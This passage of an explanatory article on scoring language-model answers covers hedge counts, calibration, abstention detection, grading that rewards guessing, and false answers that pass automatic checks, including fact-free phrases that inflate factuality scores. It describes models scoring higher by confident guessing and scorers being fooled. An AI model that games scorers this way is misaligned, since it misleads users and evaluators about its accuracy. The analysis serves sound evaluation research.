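Chen repeated the labelling with GPT-5.4 on ten samples of 100 sentences and found similar average correlations, though the two models may still have labelled individual sentences differently. In these samples, negative sentences were slightly more likely to be emphatic (correlations of 0.18 and 0.12) and no more likely to be hedged (both about 0.01). This fits poorly with Chen's broader claim that negative talk is associated with hedging.

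### Wording, confidence and accuracy

Even a perfect count of hedge words would describe only an answer's wording. Developers often want to know how confident the model is, or how likely the answer is to be right. They can estimate the model's confidence by asking the same question many times and checking whether the answers agree. Finding out how likely an answer is to be right requires checking answers against the truth.

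An answer's hedging, consistency and correctness don't always match. A model that misreads the museum passage the same way every time will keep giving Answer C without hedges, and it will always be wrong. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* describes a popular chatbot that was asked for the title of a researcher's doctoral dissertation and confidently gave three different titles, all wrong. A hedge scorer might have found no hedges in any of these responses, but their disagreement showed that the model did not have a settled answer.

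Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether hedges at least track a model's own confidence. They told 13 models to use no more than one hedge per sentence when unsure, and gave them questions from 11 datasets. They then sampled more answers to each question and had an LLM judge look for contradictions:

confidence in a sentence = 1 − (sampled answers that contradict it / all sampled answers)

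For each hedge, they averaged this confidence over the sentences that contained it. If a model's "probably" averaged 0.8 and its "possibly" 0.4 on every test, a developer could convert the words into numbers, even if people use those words differently.

The averages were fairly stable within a dataset but much less stable between datasets. When Liu and Cohan used a hedge's average to predict a model's confidence in new sentences, the mean error ranged across models from 0.08 to 0.16 on the same dataset and from 0.12 to 0.29 on other datasets. GPT-5's mean error rose from 0.11 to 0.26.

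Different hedges also had similar averages, so the choice of word carried little information. Most models ranked the hedges in a similar order on different datasets, largely because the ranking included sentences without a hedge as a category. Without that category, the rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, though it did not change for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B. For most models, then, a scorer that gives "possibly" more weight than "probably" is unlikely to do much better than one that only checks whether a hedge is present.

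One possible reason is that models are poor at putting probabilities into words. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models simulated forecasts and had them choose one of seven phrases for how likely an event was and one of seven others for how uncertain the forecast was. The models usually chose the same phrase for the same input, but did not reliably choose stronger phrases as the likelihood or, especially, the uncertainty increased. Giving them the exact summary statistics did not solve the problem. Most of the models were small, but one was GPT-5.4.

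Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, compared wording with correctness. Instead of a word list, they used a small model trained on people's ratings to turn the wording of each answer into a confidence score from 0 to 1. They report how well this score separates correct answers from wrong ones (AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing). They also report the expected calibration error (ECE), which groups answers by their confidence scores:

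ECE = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group × |accuracy − average confidence|)

A lower ECE is better. If a model's answers all sound 90% certain but only half are right, its ECE is 0.4. The table shows results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, with a plain prompt and with one that told the model to hedge when uncertain.

| Model | AUROC, plain | AUROC, told to hedge | ECE, plain | ECE, told to hedge |
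| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.43 |

With the plain prompt, the wording of GPT-5 and Llama 4 Maverick did not separate right answers from wrong ones at all. Telling the models to hedge helped Claude Sonnet 4 a great deal but GPT-5 hardly at all. A difference in hedging between two models may therefore depend on the prompt as well as the models.

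The AUROC figures also depend on abstentions, which Tao and colleagues counted as answers with a confidence of 0 but left out of the ECE. A model that abstained on the questions it would have got wrong and answered the rest without hedging would get an excellent AUROC. This may be why GPT-5 mini scored 0.76 with the plain prompt on SimpleQA, where it was right only about 20% of the time, but 0.54 on the easier NQ-Open.

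People don't fully agree on what hedges mean. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that readers could reasonably take "I believe the answer is apple" to mean 30% or 70% confidence. They collected 50,000 ratings of hedged sentences and kept only 12,762 after removing those far from the average for each intended level of confidence. This filtering probably makes the remaining sentences easier to score than ordinary ones.

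More encouragingly, Nikeghbal and colleagues found a higher rate of hedges in first answers that models later abandoned. This could mean that hedges indicate weak commitment to an answer. But the list of hedges includes "but" and "while", which a model may use to compare the options in a difficult question. Models also abandoned their first answers at very different rates, from 17.5% to 97.3%, so differences in writing style could account for some of the link.

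Frequent hedging does not show that a model has thought carefully. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also examined the written reasoning of three models, of which QwQ-32B hedged the most, at 3.9 hedges per 100 words. Yet an LLM judge found serious reconsideration in only 14% of its reasoning texts, compared with 50% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a check on 99 texts, the judge's labels had moderate to substantial agreement with human labels.

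### Detecting abstentions by phrase

A related scorer checks answers against a list of phrases such as "I don't know" or "I cannot answer". Researchers wrote many of these lists to detect refusals, in which a model declines a request, often for safety reasons.

*Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), a study of tests for bias, counts a response as a refusal if it contains "I cannot", "I can't" or "I'm not able", or if it has fewer than 50 characters. The original pattern missed "I can’t" when the model wrote it with a curly apostrophe, so the researchers had to convert the apostrophes first. The length rule makes sense for prompts that call for long responses, but on the museum test it would label Answer A an abstention, because "11 am" has five characters.

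Phrase lists can work well on a narrow task. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) studies questions that have no valid answer, and its first detector looked for terms such as "cannot", "undefined" and "no solution". A review, done mostly by a language model, found only four false alarms in 4,500 outputs. However, the paper now bases its main results on a model-assisted rubric. The same list would do worse on the museum test, where "You cannot enter before 11 am on Sundays" is a direct answer. It would also miss "The passage gives only the weekday hours", which is an abstention without any of the usual phrases.

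*Measuring What Matters* (2025) describes two alternatives, a trained classifier and an LLM judge. Ready-made classifiers may not recognise how a particular application declines requests, while an LLM judge is more flexible. If the developer controls the prompt, it is simpler to tell the model to return a fixed code when it declines, though this only works if the model follows the instruction. Nikeghbal and colleagues used such a code when they asked models to argue for wrong answers.

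An LLM judge still needs a definition of abstention. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tells its judge to count expressions of "high uncertainty", such as "I am not sure", as abstention. By that definition, Answer D might count as an abstention even though it gives a time. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found a similar problem when GPT-4.1 mini sorted models' free-form advice by whom it blamed. GPT-4.1 mini classified 40% of the responses in a small validation set as giving no verdict, compared with 15% to 19% for two human raters. They suspect it misclassified hedged advice as abstention.

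As with groundedness scores, the developer has to decide how to score the abstentions a program finds. Most well-known tests count them as wrong.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that this choice encourages models to make things up. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, and both a wrong answer and an abstention score 0. If a model's best guess has a probability p of being right, the expected scores are:

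abstaining = 0

guessing = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

A guess with any probability p above zero of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know", which never earns a point. The paper proves that such a guess always exists if the number of possible answers is finite and at least one is correct. The probabilities of the n possible answers then add up to at least 1, so the most likely answer has a probability of at least 1/n. For example, if a model's only information is that the museum opens on the hour, there are 24 possible times, and its best guess has at least a 4% chance of being right.

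The result changes if a wrong answer costs k points:

guessing = p − k(1 − p)

This is positive only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). The table shows the expected score for a guess, compared with 0 for abstaining.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.1 | −0.8 | −2.6 |
| 30% | 0.3 | −0.4 | −1.8 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

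If the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point, a model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure, and if the penalty is 3 points, only when it is more than 75% sure. The United Nations University compares this approach to older versions of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, which also took off points for wrong answers. On a multiple-choice test with five options, a penalty of a quarter of a point makes a blind guess worth zero on average.

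A penalty for wrong answers can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. On the other 40, one model abstains and the other guesses, getting four right. Without a penalty, the guessing model scores higher, 64 to 60. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, its 36 wrong answers reduce its score to 28, while the abstaining model still has 60.

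*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the same argument and lists widely used tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. The mathematics shows which strategy scores best on such tests, but not how much of real models' guessing the tests cause. OpenAI says that most evaluations encourage guessing, though they do not directly cause hallucinations. The effect therefore depends on how much developers train and select models to do well on these tests.

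In a later *Nature* article, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) propose "open rubric" tests, in which the model is told how errors are penalised. A model could then guess freely when errors carry no penalty and abstain more often as the penalty rises. To do this well, it needs a good estimate of its own chance of being right, so the test would measure how well it estimates that chance as well as what it knows.

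This scheme doesn't handle hedged answers well. Under containment, D gets full marks, so a model could add "but I am not certain" to every answer without lowering its score. If the scorer instead treated all hedged answers as abstentions, D would get 0 despite giving the right time.

A penalty also increases the effect of mistakes in detecting abstentions on the score. With a penalty of 3, the abstention "The passage gives only the weekday hours" scores −3 instead of 0 if the phrase list misses it. The false answer "You cannot enter before 9 am on Sundays" scores 0 instead of −3 if "cannot" causes it to be counted as an abstention.

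## How can a fluent false answer pass every check?

A developer who doesn't trust any single scorer can require answers to pass several. The table collects the museum scores from the earlier sections and adds an answer that copies the source text word for word. The hedge column uses van Nuenen and Sachdeva's word list.

| Answer | True? | Exact match | Token F1 | Contains "11 am" | K-Precision | Hedges | Supported claims |
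| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A ("11 am") | yes | 1 | 1.00 | yes | 1.00 | 0 | 1/1 |
| B (true, wordy) | yes | 0 | 0.27 | yes | 0.69 | 0 | 2/2 |
| C (times swapped) | no | 0 | 0.27 | yes | 1.00 | 0 | 0/2 |
| D (hedged) | yes | 0 | 0.27 | yes | 0.54 | 1 | 1/1 |
| "9 am" | no | 0 | 0.50 | no | 1.00 | 0 | 0/1 |
| Copy of the source text | yes | 0 | 0.27 | yes | 1.00 | 0 | 2/2 |

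Suppose an answer passes if it contains "11 am", has a K-Precision of at least 0.6 and contains no hedges. A, B and the copied passage pass, and D fails because it expresses doubt. C also passes, although both its times are wrong.

C and the copied passage consist of the same 13 tokens in a different order. K-Precision and the hedge count don't depend on token order, and containment only requires "11" followed by "am", which both texts include. C and the copy therefore get the same result from every scorer in the table except the claim check, so no other threshold, and no formula that combines the other scores, can accept one and reject the other.

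The word-based checks test whether the right time appears, whether the words come from the source and whether the answer sounds sure, but not whether it matches each time to the right day. Swapping the times doesn't make the sentence less fluent, since either time fits in either place.

### False answers that defeat different checks

Swapping values is only one way to get past a scorer. The next table lists six kinds of bad answer, the checks each can pass, and whether a claim-by-claim comparison with the source can catch it.

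| Kind | Museum example | Checks it can pass | Can a claim check catch it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swapped values | Answer C | containment, K-Precision, hedge count | yes, if each time stays with its day |
| Changed number | "The museum opens at 10 am on weekdays and at 11 am on Sundays" | containment, K-Precision, hedge count | yes |
| Negation | "The museum never opens at 11 am on Sundays" | containment, K-Precision, hedge count | yes, but checkers often misread negation |
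| Wrong entity | the hours of another museum with the same name, whose page is also in the source | K-Precision, hedge count | not if it accepts support from either page |
| Misleading omission | "It opens at 11 am on Sundays", when the source adds that the galleries stay closed until 2 pm | containment, K-Precision, hedge count | no |
| Wrong or outdated source | "11 am", after the museum has moved its Sunday opening to noon | every check against the old page | no |

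Swapped values, changed numbers and negations produce at least one claim that conflicts with the source, so a careful comparison can find the error. In the other three cases, the source may support every claim. The error lies in what the claim is about, what the answer leaves out, or the source itself.

On K-Precision, the answer with the changed number scores 0.92 and the one with the negation scores 0.88, well above the 0.69 of the true answer B. A larger test showed the same pattern. *Understanding the gap in evaluation frameworks and metrics for RAG-based question-answering system* (Mehta, Ojo and Curry, 2026) used a small Llama model to rewrite answers from four question sets in eight ways, and kept 500 of the results after a manual review. Some rewrites preserved the meaning, such as by using synonyms, while others changed it with a new number or a negation. The paper measured how well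 each scorer ranked the rewrites that kept the meaning above those that changed it (AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing).

For rewrites involving numbers, token F1 and embedding similarity each had an AUROC of 0.11, much worse than guessing. They usually scored the false answer higher because changing 100 to 101 alters only one word, while an accurate paraphrase alters several. A faithfulness score that uses a language model to compare the answer with the source reached 0.85.

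Negation was harder to detect. BERTScore recall had an AUROC of 0.30, the faithfulness score 0.54 and a language model's judgement of the meaning 0.70. The 0.54 is hardly better than guessing, though Mehta and colleagues describe it as relatively good. The exact figures are also somewhat uncertain. The 500 answers were spread over eight kinds of change and a control, which leaves about 55 for each, and since almost any new number changes the meaning, there may have been few answers with the same meaning to compare with.

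A false biography can pass a fact check by mixing facts about people who share a name. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) collected 500 names that are each shared by several people, gave language models passages from Wikipedia, and asked for a biography of each person. One Llama 2 model wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year is a swimmer's and the death year is an American football figure's, so the biography describes no real person. It still scored 100% on FActScore because Wikipedia supports each claim for one Dick Hanley or the other.

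Chiang and Lee changed the score so that all claims that seem to describe one person must be supported by a single person's page. Under this rule, models that mixed people up scored 8% to 16% lower, based on human annotation. The same rule would help with two museums of the same name, but the checker would have to work out which claims a reader would take to be about the same museum, which is harder than checking each claim separately.

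True statements can also mislead when they are in the wrong order. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a test called MontageLie from 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. A language model split each summary into events, a program shuffled the events, and the model wrote a new story in which they happened in the shuffled order. In one example, a man was violent before a woman left him and went out with someone else. The false version puts the outing first, so it seems to have provoked the violence.

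FActScore had an AUROC of 0.50 on MontageLie, the same as guessing. This is expected because the false story contains the same events as the true one, and FActScore checks each claim on its own. GPT-4o mini, the model that did the checking, reached 0.64 when it compared the whole story with the source. Zheng and colleagues also propose a claim check that tests the order of events, which beats the older claim-by-claim methods by over 8%. They didn't test the largest models of the time, so 0.64 is weak evidence of what a current LLM judge could do. The FActScore result should hold for better models too, because a model given one claim at a time has no information about the order of the claims.

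A simple omission, like not mentioning the closed galleries, is even harder to detect from the claims because nothing in the answer looks wrong. A coverage score can catch it, but only if someone has put the galleries' opening time on the list of relevant facts.

If a source is wrong, a model that follows its instructions perfectly will repeat the error. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, tested this by altering one fact in the passages behind each question. One passage reported that attendance in the WNBA, the women's basketball league, had risen by 48%, which they changed to 35%. Three models answered from the altered passages without being told about the change. About half of their answers repeated the false value, and only 1% to 3% gave just the original one. The rest mostly avoided the altered fact or declined to answer.

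The answer "35%" is grounded in the altered passage. Selvam and Ghosh gave the original passages to three LLM judges (GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash), which flagged 84.6% of the answers that had followed the false text. They could do so because they had better evidence than the models that wrote the answers. A checker usually gets the same passages as the model, so an answer that follows a false passage appears grounded.

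### Why adding checks may not help

Mehta and colleagues recommend combining scorers with different weaknesses, such as a language model's judgement and embedding similarity, but report no results for the combination. Whether this works depends on how often the scorers make the same mistakes.

Suppose two checks each pass 20% of false answers. If their mistakes are independent, both will pass 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of them. If they always pass the same false answers, requiring both still lets through 20%. The general formula for two checks with equal pass rates is:

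share of false answers that pass both = p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

Here p is the share of false answers that each check passes, and ρ is the correlation between the two checks' verdicts on those answers. If p is 20% and ρ is 0.4, about 10% of false answers pass both checks. That is two and a half times the 4% the developer expected from independent checks, though less than the 20% that would pass if the checks were identical.

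The correlation between two scorers has to be calculated from false answers alone. They can agree on nearly every answer because most answers are good, so their overall agreement is weak evidence that they pass the same bad ones.

A second check also rejects some good answers. If each check wrongly rejects 10% of good answers and these mistakes are independent, requiring answers to pass both will reject 19% of the good ones. If the second check passes every false answer that the first one passes but rejects more good ones, adding it makes the test worse.

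Containment and K-Precision fail together on answers like C, even though one uses the reference answer and the other uses the source text, because both check for the right words and C contains them. If a fifth of a model's false answers swap values and the rest use words from outside the source and the reference, both checks will pass the same fifth. Adding token recall and a hedge count would not catch those answers either.

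LLM judges also share mistakes, even when they come from different companies. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how one sentence relates to another: whether it follows, conflicts, or does neither. The test used 1,000 pairs of sentences with labels from 100 people each, and the majority label counted as correct. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

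effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

With k = 9 judges, the result is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair on average. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent judges of the same accuracy. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs and the best single judge on 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

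Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" are defensible readings. This probably makes the judges look more alike than they would on clear-cut questions like the museum's hours. But differences in difficulty, measured by human disagreement, explained only 7% to 14% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

Giving a judge different evidence may help more than choosing a different model. In the experiment by Selvam and Ghosh, three judges checked each answer, and one of them was the same model that had written it. That judge caught 0.5 percentage points fewer of the planted errors than the other two, a difference well within the margin of error. The writer had read the altered passage and the judges had read the original, so the error was visible whichever model did the judging. This might not hold for errors that come from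 a model's training, because the same model could make the same mistake when judging.

### Three scores that failed together

In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha gave each answer three related scores: embedding similarity to the source, entailment, and the share of the answer's words that resembled no word in the source. Sinha averaged the three into a suspicion score and flagged answers above a threshold as false.

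Sinha set the threshold with a method called conformal prediction, which sorts a set of answers known to be false by score. To catch about 95% of false answers, the method places the threshold so that only the lowest-scoring 5% fall below it. With 599 false answers, the threshold would be the 30th-lowest score. The method guarantees roughly that catch rate on new false answers if they resemble the ones used to set the threshold. It guarantees nothing about false alarms, which are good answers that the detector flags.

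| Test set | Where the false answers came from | False answers caught | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions | answers to other questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| WikiBio | GPT-3 | 96.5% | 50% |
| RAGTruth | six models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2 | 94.5% | 88% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 94.5% | 100% |

The detector was nearly perfect on Natural Questions, where Sinha had replaced correct answers with answers to other questions on similar topics. Such a mistake, like giving the ticket price when asked about Sunday hours, is much easier to detect than the swapped times in C. A developer who tested a detector only on such answers would think it was ready for use. On HaluEval, the detector caught nearly all the false answers, but only because it flagged almost every answer, including the correct ones.

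The 100% false-alarm rate means that the score was useless on HaluEval at this setting, not that it was systematically wrong. Even a score that carried no information would have to flag about 95% of good answers to catch 95% of false ones. Accepting a lower catch rate did not help much, since the detector still flagged 90% of good answers when it caught 81% of false ones.

Averaging the scores made no difference either. Separately, embedding similarity and entailment each gave 100% false alarms on HaluEval, and the word-level score gave 98%. Sinha then tried several other detectors on the same data:

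| Detector | False answers caught | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's large embedding model | 95% | 100% |
| Cross-encoder (reads source and answer together) | 95% | 99% |
| Two entailment models combined | 93% | 57% |
| GPT-4o mini as a judge | 67% | 7% |

The judge was clearly better, but it missed a third of the false answers, which weakens the paper's claim that its result proves reasoning solves a problem that similarity cannot. The judge also had a much lower catch rate than the other detectors, which makes false alarms easier to avoid. Sinha estimated the original detector's false alarm rate at the same 67% catch rate and got about 78%, so the difference in catch rates explains little of the gap in false alarms.

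The entailment result fits less well with the paper's conclusion that the failure is inherent in such methods. Using two entailment models together cut false alarms from 100% to 57%. That is still too many for most uses, but it suggests that the choice of entailment model matters a lot.

The paper also reports that the scores of good and false HaluEval answers overlapped by only 28%, which is hard to reconcile with its other statistics. With so little overlap, some threshold should have separated most of the good answers from the false ones. Yet the average scores were 0.302 for good answers and 0.332 for false ones, with standard deviations of 0.12 and 0.14. Bell curves with those values would overlap by about 90%, which fits the false alarms much better. The 28% probably measures something other than the usual overlap between distributions.

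The models that wrote these answers are also old, and current models make different mistakes. Sinha argues that better models make errors that are harder to detect this way because they stay closer to the source. In a manual review of 30 answers from each set, 87% of the false HaluEval answers were subtle rewordings or faulty inferences, while 73% of those from the older GPT-3 contained invented facts. The trend is plausible, but two datasets with different tasks are not enough to establish it.

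### Adding phrases that contain no facts

An older study of summaries may explain why scorers built in such different ways fail together. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) tested six scorers in common use at the time. They first trained a small neural network on simple features that don't show whether a statement is true, such as the summary's length relative to the source, the share of new words, and the overlap in names and word pairs.

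The network predicted human judgements about as well as some of the complex scorers, though worse than the best three. It could also predict the scorers' outputs, with correlations that Ramprasad and Wallace describe as moderate to strong. If several scorers largely follow the same simple features, they will tend to pass the same false answers. A correlation can't prove that the scorers rely on these features, so the researchers also edited the summaries to see how the scores changed.

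Adding phrases such as "the document discusses" to a summary shouldn't raise its score, because they contain no facts. In the vulnerable scorers, it typically raised the score by 0.10 to 0.15 points on a scale from 0 to 1, about as much as correcting the summary's actual errors. Replacing the whole summary with such a phrase raised the score by over 0.2 points.

The table shows four examples that they selected to illustrate the effect.

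| Scorer | Original summary | Phrase alone | Summary plus phrase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiniCheck | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| UniEval | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| AlignScore | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| SummaC | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.85 |

For MiniCheck and UniEval, the final score is the average of the two scores before it, so an empty phrase that scores 0.98 can hide a sentence that scores 0.005. Taking the minimum instead would have kept MiniCheck's final score at 0.005. Adding true sentences can similarly inflate a claim-by-claim score. C scores 0/2, but adding two true sentences from the museum's website would raise it to 2/4 without correcting either of the wrong times.

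A GPT model prompted to score the summaries was harder to fool. Its scores fell when the phrases were added, and in several cases its explanations identified them as misleading. But its score rose when a disclaimer about possible differences in interpretation replaced the entire summary. Ramprasad and Wallace also warn that such a model may rely on information from its training instead of the document. It could then approve a true statement that the document doesn't support, or an outdated statement that contradicts a newer document.

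*Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) later tested how stable such scorers are on long documents. It included four scorers from the earlier study and two others, but did not repeat the experiment with empty phrases. The researchers had GPT-4o edit summaries of stories, court judgments and scientific papers in seven ways that should not make them less accurate, then compared the scores before and after. Scores from a larger, 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck changed little under most edits, but still shifted when a sentence expressed the same fact with a negation. UniEval's scores also shifted under the negation edit, on all three types of document.

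The study has no human labels, so it can show that a score is unstable but not which of the two scores is right. Mujahid and colleagues also varied how much surrounding source text the scorers received with each retrieved sentence. On the court judgments, AlignScore's average for the same unedited summaries was 0.36 with only the retrieved sentence and 0.64 with two sentences added on either side. With a pass threshold of 0.5, changing that setting alone could change whether a typical summary passed.

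## What do a mean and a pass rate hide when every score is right?

A summary of scores can mislead even if the scorer never makes a mistake. Suppose a perfect scorer grades 100 answers from each of two systems. System X gets 0.90 on every answer, while system Y gets 1.0 on 90 answers and 0 on the other 10. Both have a mean of 0.90, but their pass rates differ:

| Threshold | X passes | Y passes |
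| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 100% | 90% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 90% |

System X's answers might all have a small flaw, while one in ten of system Y's is completely wrong. The pass threshold determines which system looks better, so a developer who sets it after seeing the scores can choose the result.

If scores run from 0 to 1, a mean m puts only loose limits on the pass rate at a threshold t:

lowest pass rate = (m − t) / (1 − t), or 0 if that is negative

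highest pass rate = m / t, or 1 if that is more than 1

If the mean score is 0.90, the pass rate could be from about 50% to 100% at a threshold of 0.8, and from 0% to about 95% at a threshold of 0.95.

In *CLASHarness* (2026), a test of AI agents (models that carry out tasks by using software), GPT-6 Astra had a mean score of 66.8% but a pass rate of 28.7%. The tasks it failed must have averaged at least 53%, because the ones it passed can't have scored above 100%. Claude Sonnet 5, on its low reasoning setting, had a mean of 53.7% and a pass rate of 13.8%. GPT-6 Astra's mean was about a quarter higher than Claude Sonnet 5's, but its pass rate was about twice as high.

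Partial credit can also reverse a ranking. *Incident-Arena* (2026) tests how agents handle faults in software systems. GPT-6 Astra passed 59% of its trials and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54%, but Claude completed more of the tracked actions (74% against 70%). In one application, both models completed every tracked action, yet GPT-6 Astra passed only 53% of those trials and Claude 27%.

Small changes to a threshold often matter less. *Claw-Eval* (2026), another test of agents, ranks models by the share of tasks on which they score at least 0.75 in all three tries. Moving the threshold to 0.70 or 0.80 gave similar rankings, with a Kendall's τ of 0.89 and 0.93 against the original. At 0.90, τ fell to 0.74, so about one in eight pairs of models swapped order. Publishing the pass rate at several thresholds would let readers see whether a ranking depends on the choice of threshold.

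### Averaging different kinds of score

An average over different kinds of task can hide a weakness in one of them. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 32% of its attempts overall, but in 69% of retail attempts and 8% of car insurance attempts.

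Averaging scores for different properties can also let a strength in one offset a serious failure in another. Suppose perfect scorers rate museum answer C, which swaps the two opening times, for fluency, relevance, brevity and correctness. It gets 1, 1, 1 and 0, so its average is 0.75. With k equally weighted scores, failing completely on one lowers the average by only 1/k. If the developer adds six more properties on which C does well, its average rises to 0.90, even though the answer still gives the wrong time.

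Multiplying the scores prevents high scores from making up for a 0, because a single 0 makes the product 0. Li and colleagues do this with checks that each return 0 or 1, so an attempt passes only if every check does. But a minor flaw then counts as much as a serious one. A developer can avoid both problems by requiring correctness and averaging only the properties that can reasonably be traded against each other.

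### Which answers count

A pass rate can depend more on the choice of denominator than on the answers. Suppose one model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 30. A second model answers all 100 and gets 75 right. The first model's pass rate is 60% if abstentions count in the denominator and about 86% if they don't, while the second model's is 75% either way.

| Treatment of abstentions | First model | Second model |
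| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failures | 60/100 = 60% | 75% |
| Leave out | 60/70 = 86% | 75% |
| Count as passes | 90/100 = 90% | 75% |

The first model's three figures are all correct, but they measure different things. The model has a 60% chance of giving the right answer, an 86% chance of being right when it answers, and a 90% chance of not giving a wrong answer.

Answers with nothing to check can also count as passes, as probably happened when the biomedical model without a source scored 0.978 for faithfulness. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in a method that deletes doubtful claims from answers. The method scores each claim and sets a threshold by conformal prediction, as Sinha did for whole answers. For each question in a labelled calibration set, it finds the lowest threshold at which all the surviving claims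 are true. It then picks a threshold high enough for the desired share of those questions. For a 90% target and 50 questions, it takes the 46th-lowest value. On new questions, it deletes every claim that scores at or below this threshold.

If the new questions resemble the calibration set, at least 90% of the filtered answers should contain no false claim. But an empty answer contains no false claim either, so the usual measure of factuality counts it as a success. Chen and colleagues therefore propose reporting two more figures. The non-empty rate is the share of answers with at least one claim left, and non-vacuous factuality is the share of those answers in which every remaining claim is true. The three are related:

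factuality = (1 − non-empty rate) + non-empty rate × non-vacuous factuality

Suppose the filter empties 60 of 100 answers, and 30 of the other 40 contain only true claims. Factuality is 90%, which meets the target, but the non-empty rate is 40% and non-vacuous factuality is 75%.

The experiments covered biographies, mathematics problems and questions typed into a search engine. The model always had a reference text meant to be enough to answer from, so an empty answer was a failure. At strict targets, all the scorers removed many true claims along with the false ones, and many answers were left empty.

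Chen and colleagues also replaced a quarter of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones, which pushed factuality below the target. Adding enough false claims to the calibration set brought factuality back up, which would have looked like a complete repair if they had measured only factuality, but the non-empty rate fell sharply.

Non-vacuous factuality can also mislead on its own, because it excludes empty answers. A filter that kept one true claim in one answer and emptied every other answer would score 100%. An answer can also be true and non-empty but useless, such as "The museum opens at 9 am on weekdays" in reply to the question about Sundays. The paper therefore adds sufficient correctness, which measures whether the text contains enough correct information to answer the question.

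### Ten passes in ten

If a model passes 10 of 10 questions, its measured pass rate is 100%, but its true rate on similar questions could be much lower. The usual 95% confidence interval assumes that the error in a pass rate p from n questions follows a bell curve (the normal approximation):

normal interval = p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

When p is 1, the part after the ± sign is 0, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval avoids this by asking which true pass rates are compatible with the result, using the spread that each of those rates would produce:

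Wilson interval = [p + z²/(2n) ± (z/(2n)) × √(4np(1 − p) + z²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here z is again 1.96. For a perfect result, the lower end simplifies to n / (n + z²), which is 10/13.84, or 72%.

A Bayesian interval gives similar results. The usual method starts with a uniform prior, which treats every true pass rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and updates it with the observed passes and failures. The result is a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + passes and 1 + failures, and the interval covers its middle 95%.

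| Result | Normal | Wilson | Bayesian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 of 10 | 100% to 100% | 72% to 100% | 72% to 100% |
| 9 of 10 | 71% to 109% | 60% to 98% | 59% to 98% |
| 90 of 100 | 84% to 96% | 83% to 94% | 83% to 94% |

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals on simulated results with known true pass rates. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the normal approximation.) They drew 100 true rates at random and, for each rate, simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). A 95% confidence interval should contain the true rate in 95% of the simulations. At 100 questions, the normal interval did so in only 92.5%, and it did worse on smaller tests.

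Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the observed answers, also did badly. Resampling ten passes can only ever produce more passes. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals were close to their stated confidence at every size. Bowyer and colleagues recommend different intervals for different situations:

| Situation | Recommended interval |
| --- | --- |
| One model, independent questions | Wilson, or Bayesian with a uniform prior |
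| One model, questions in related groups | Bayesian, with a separate pass rate for each group |
| Two models, only their overall results known | Bayesian, for the difference or the odds ratio |
| Two models, same questions | Bayesian, using the paired results |
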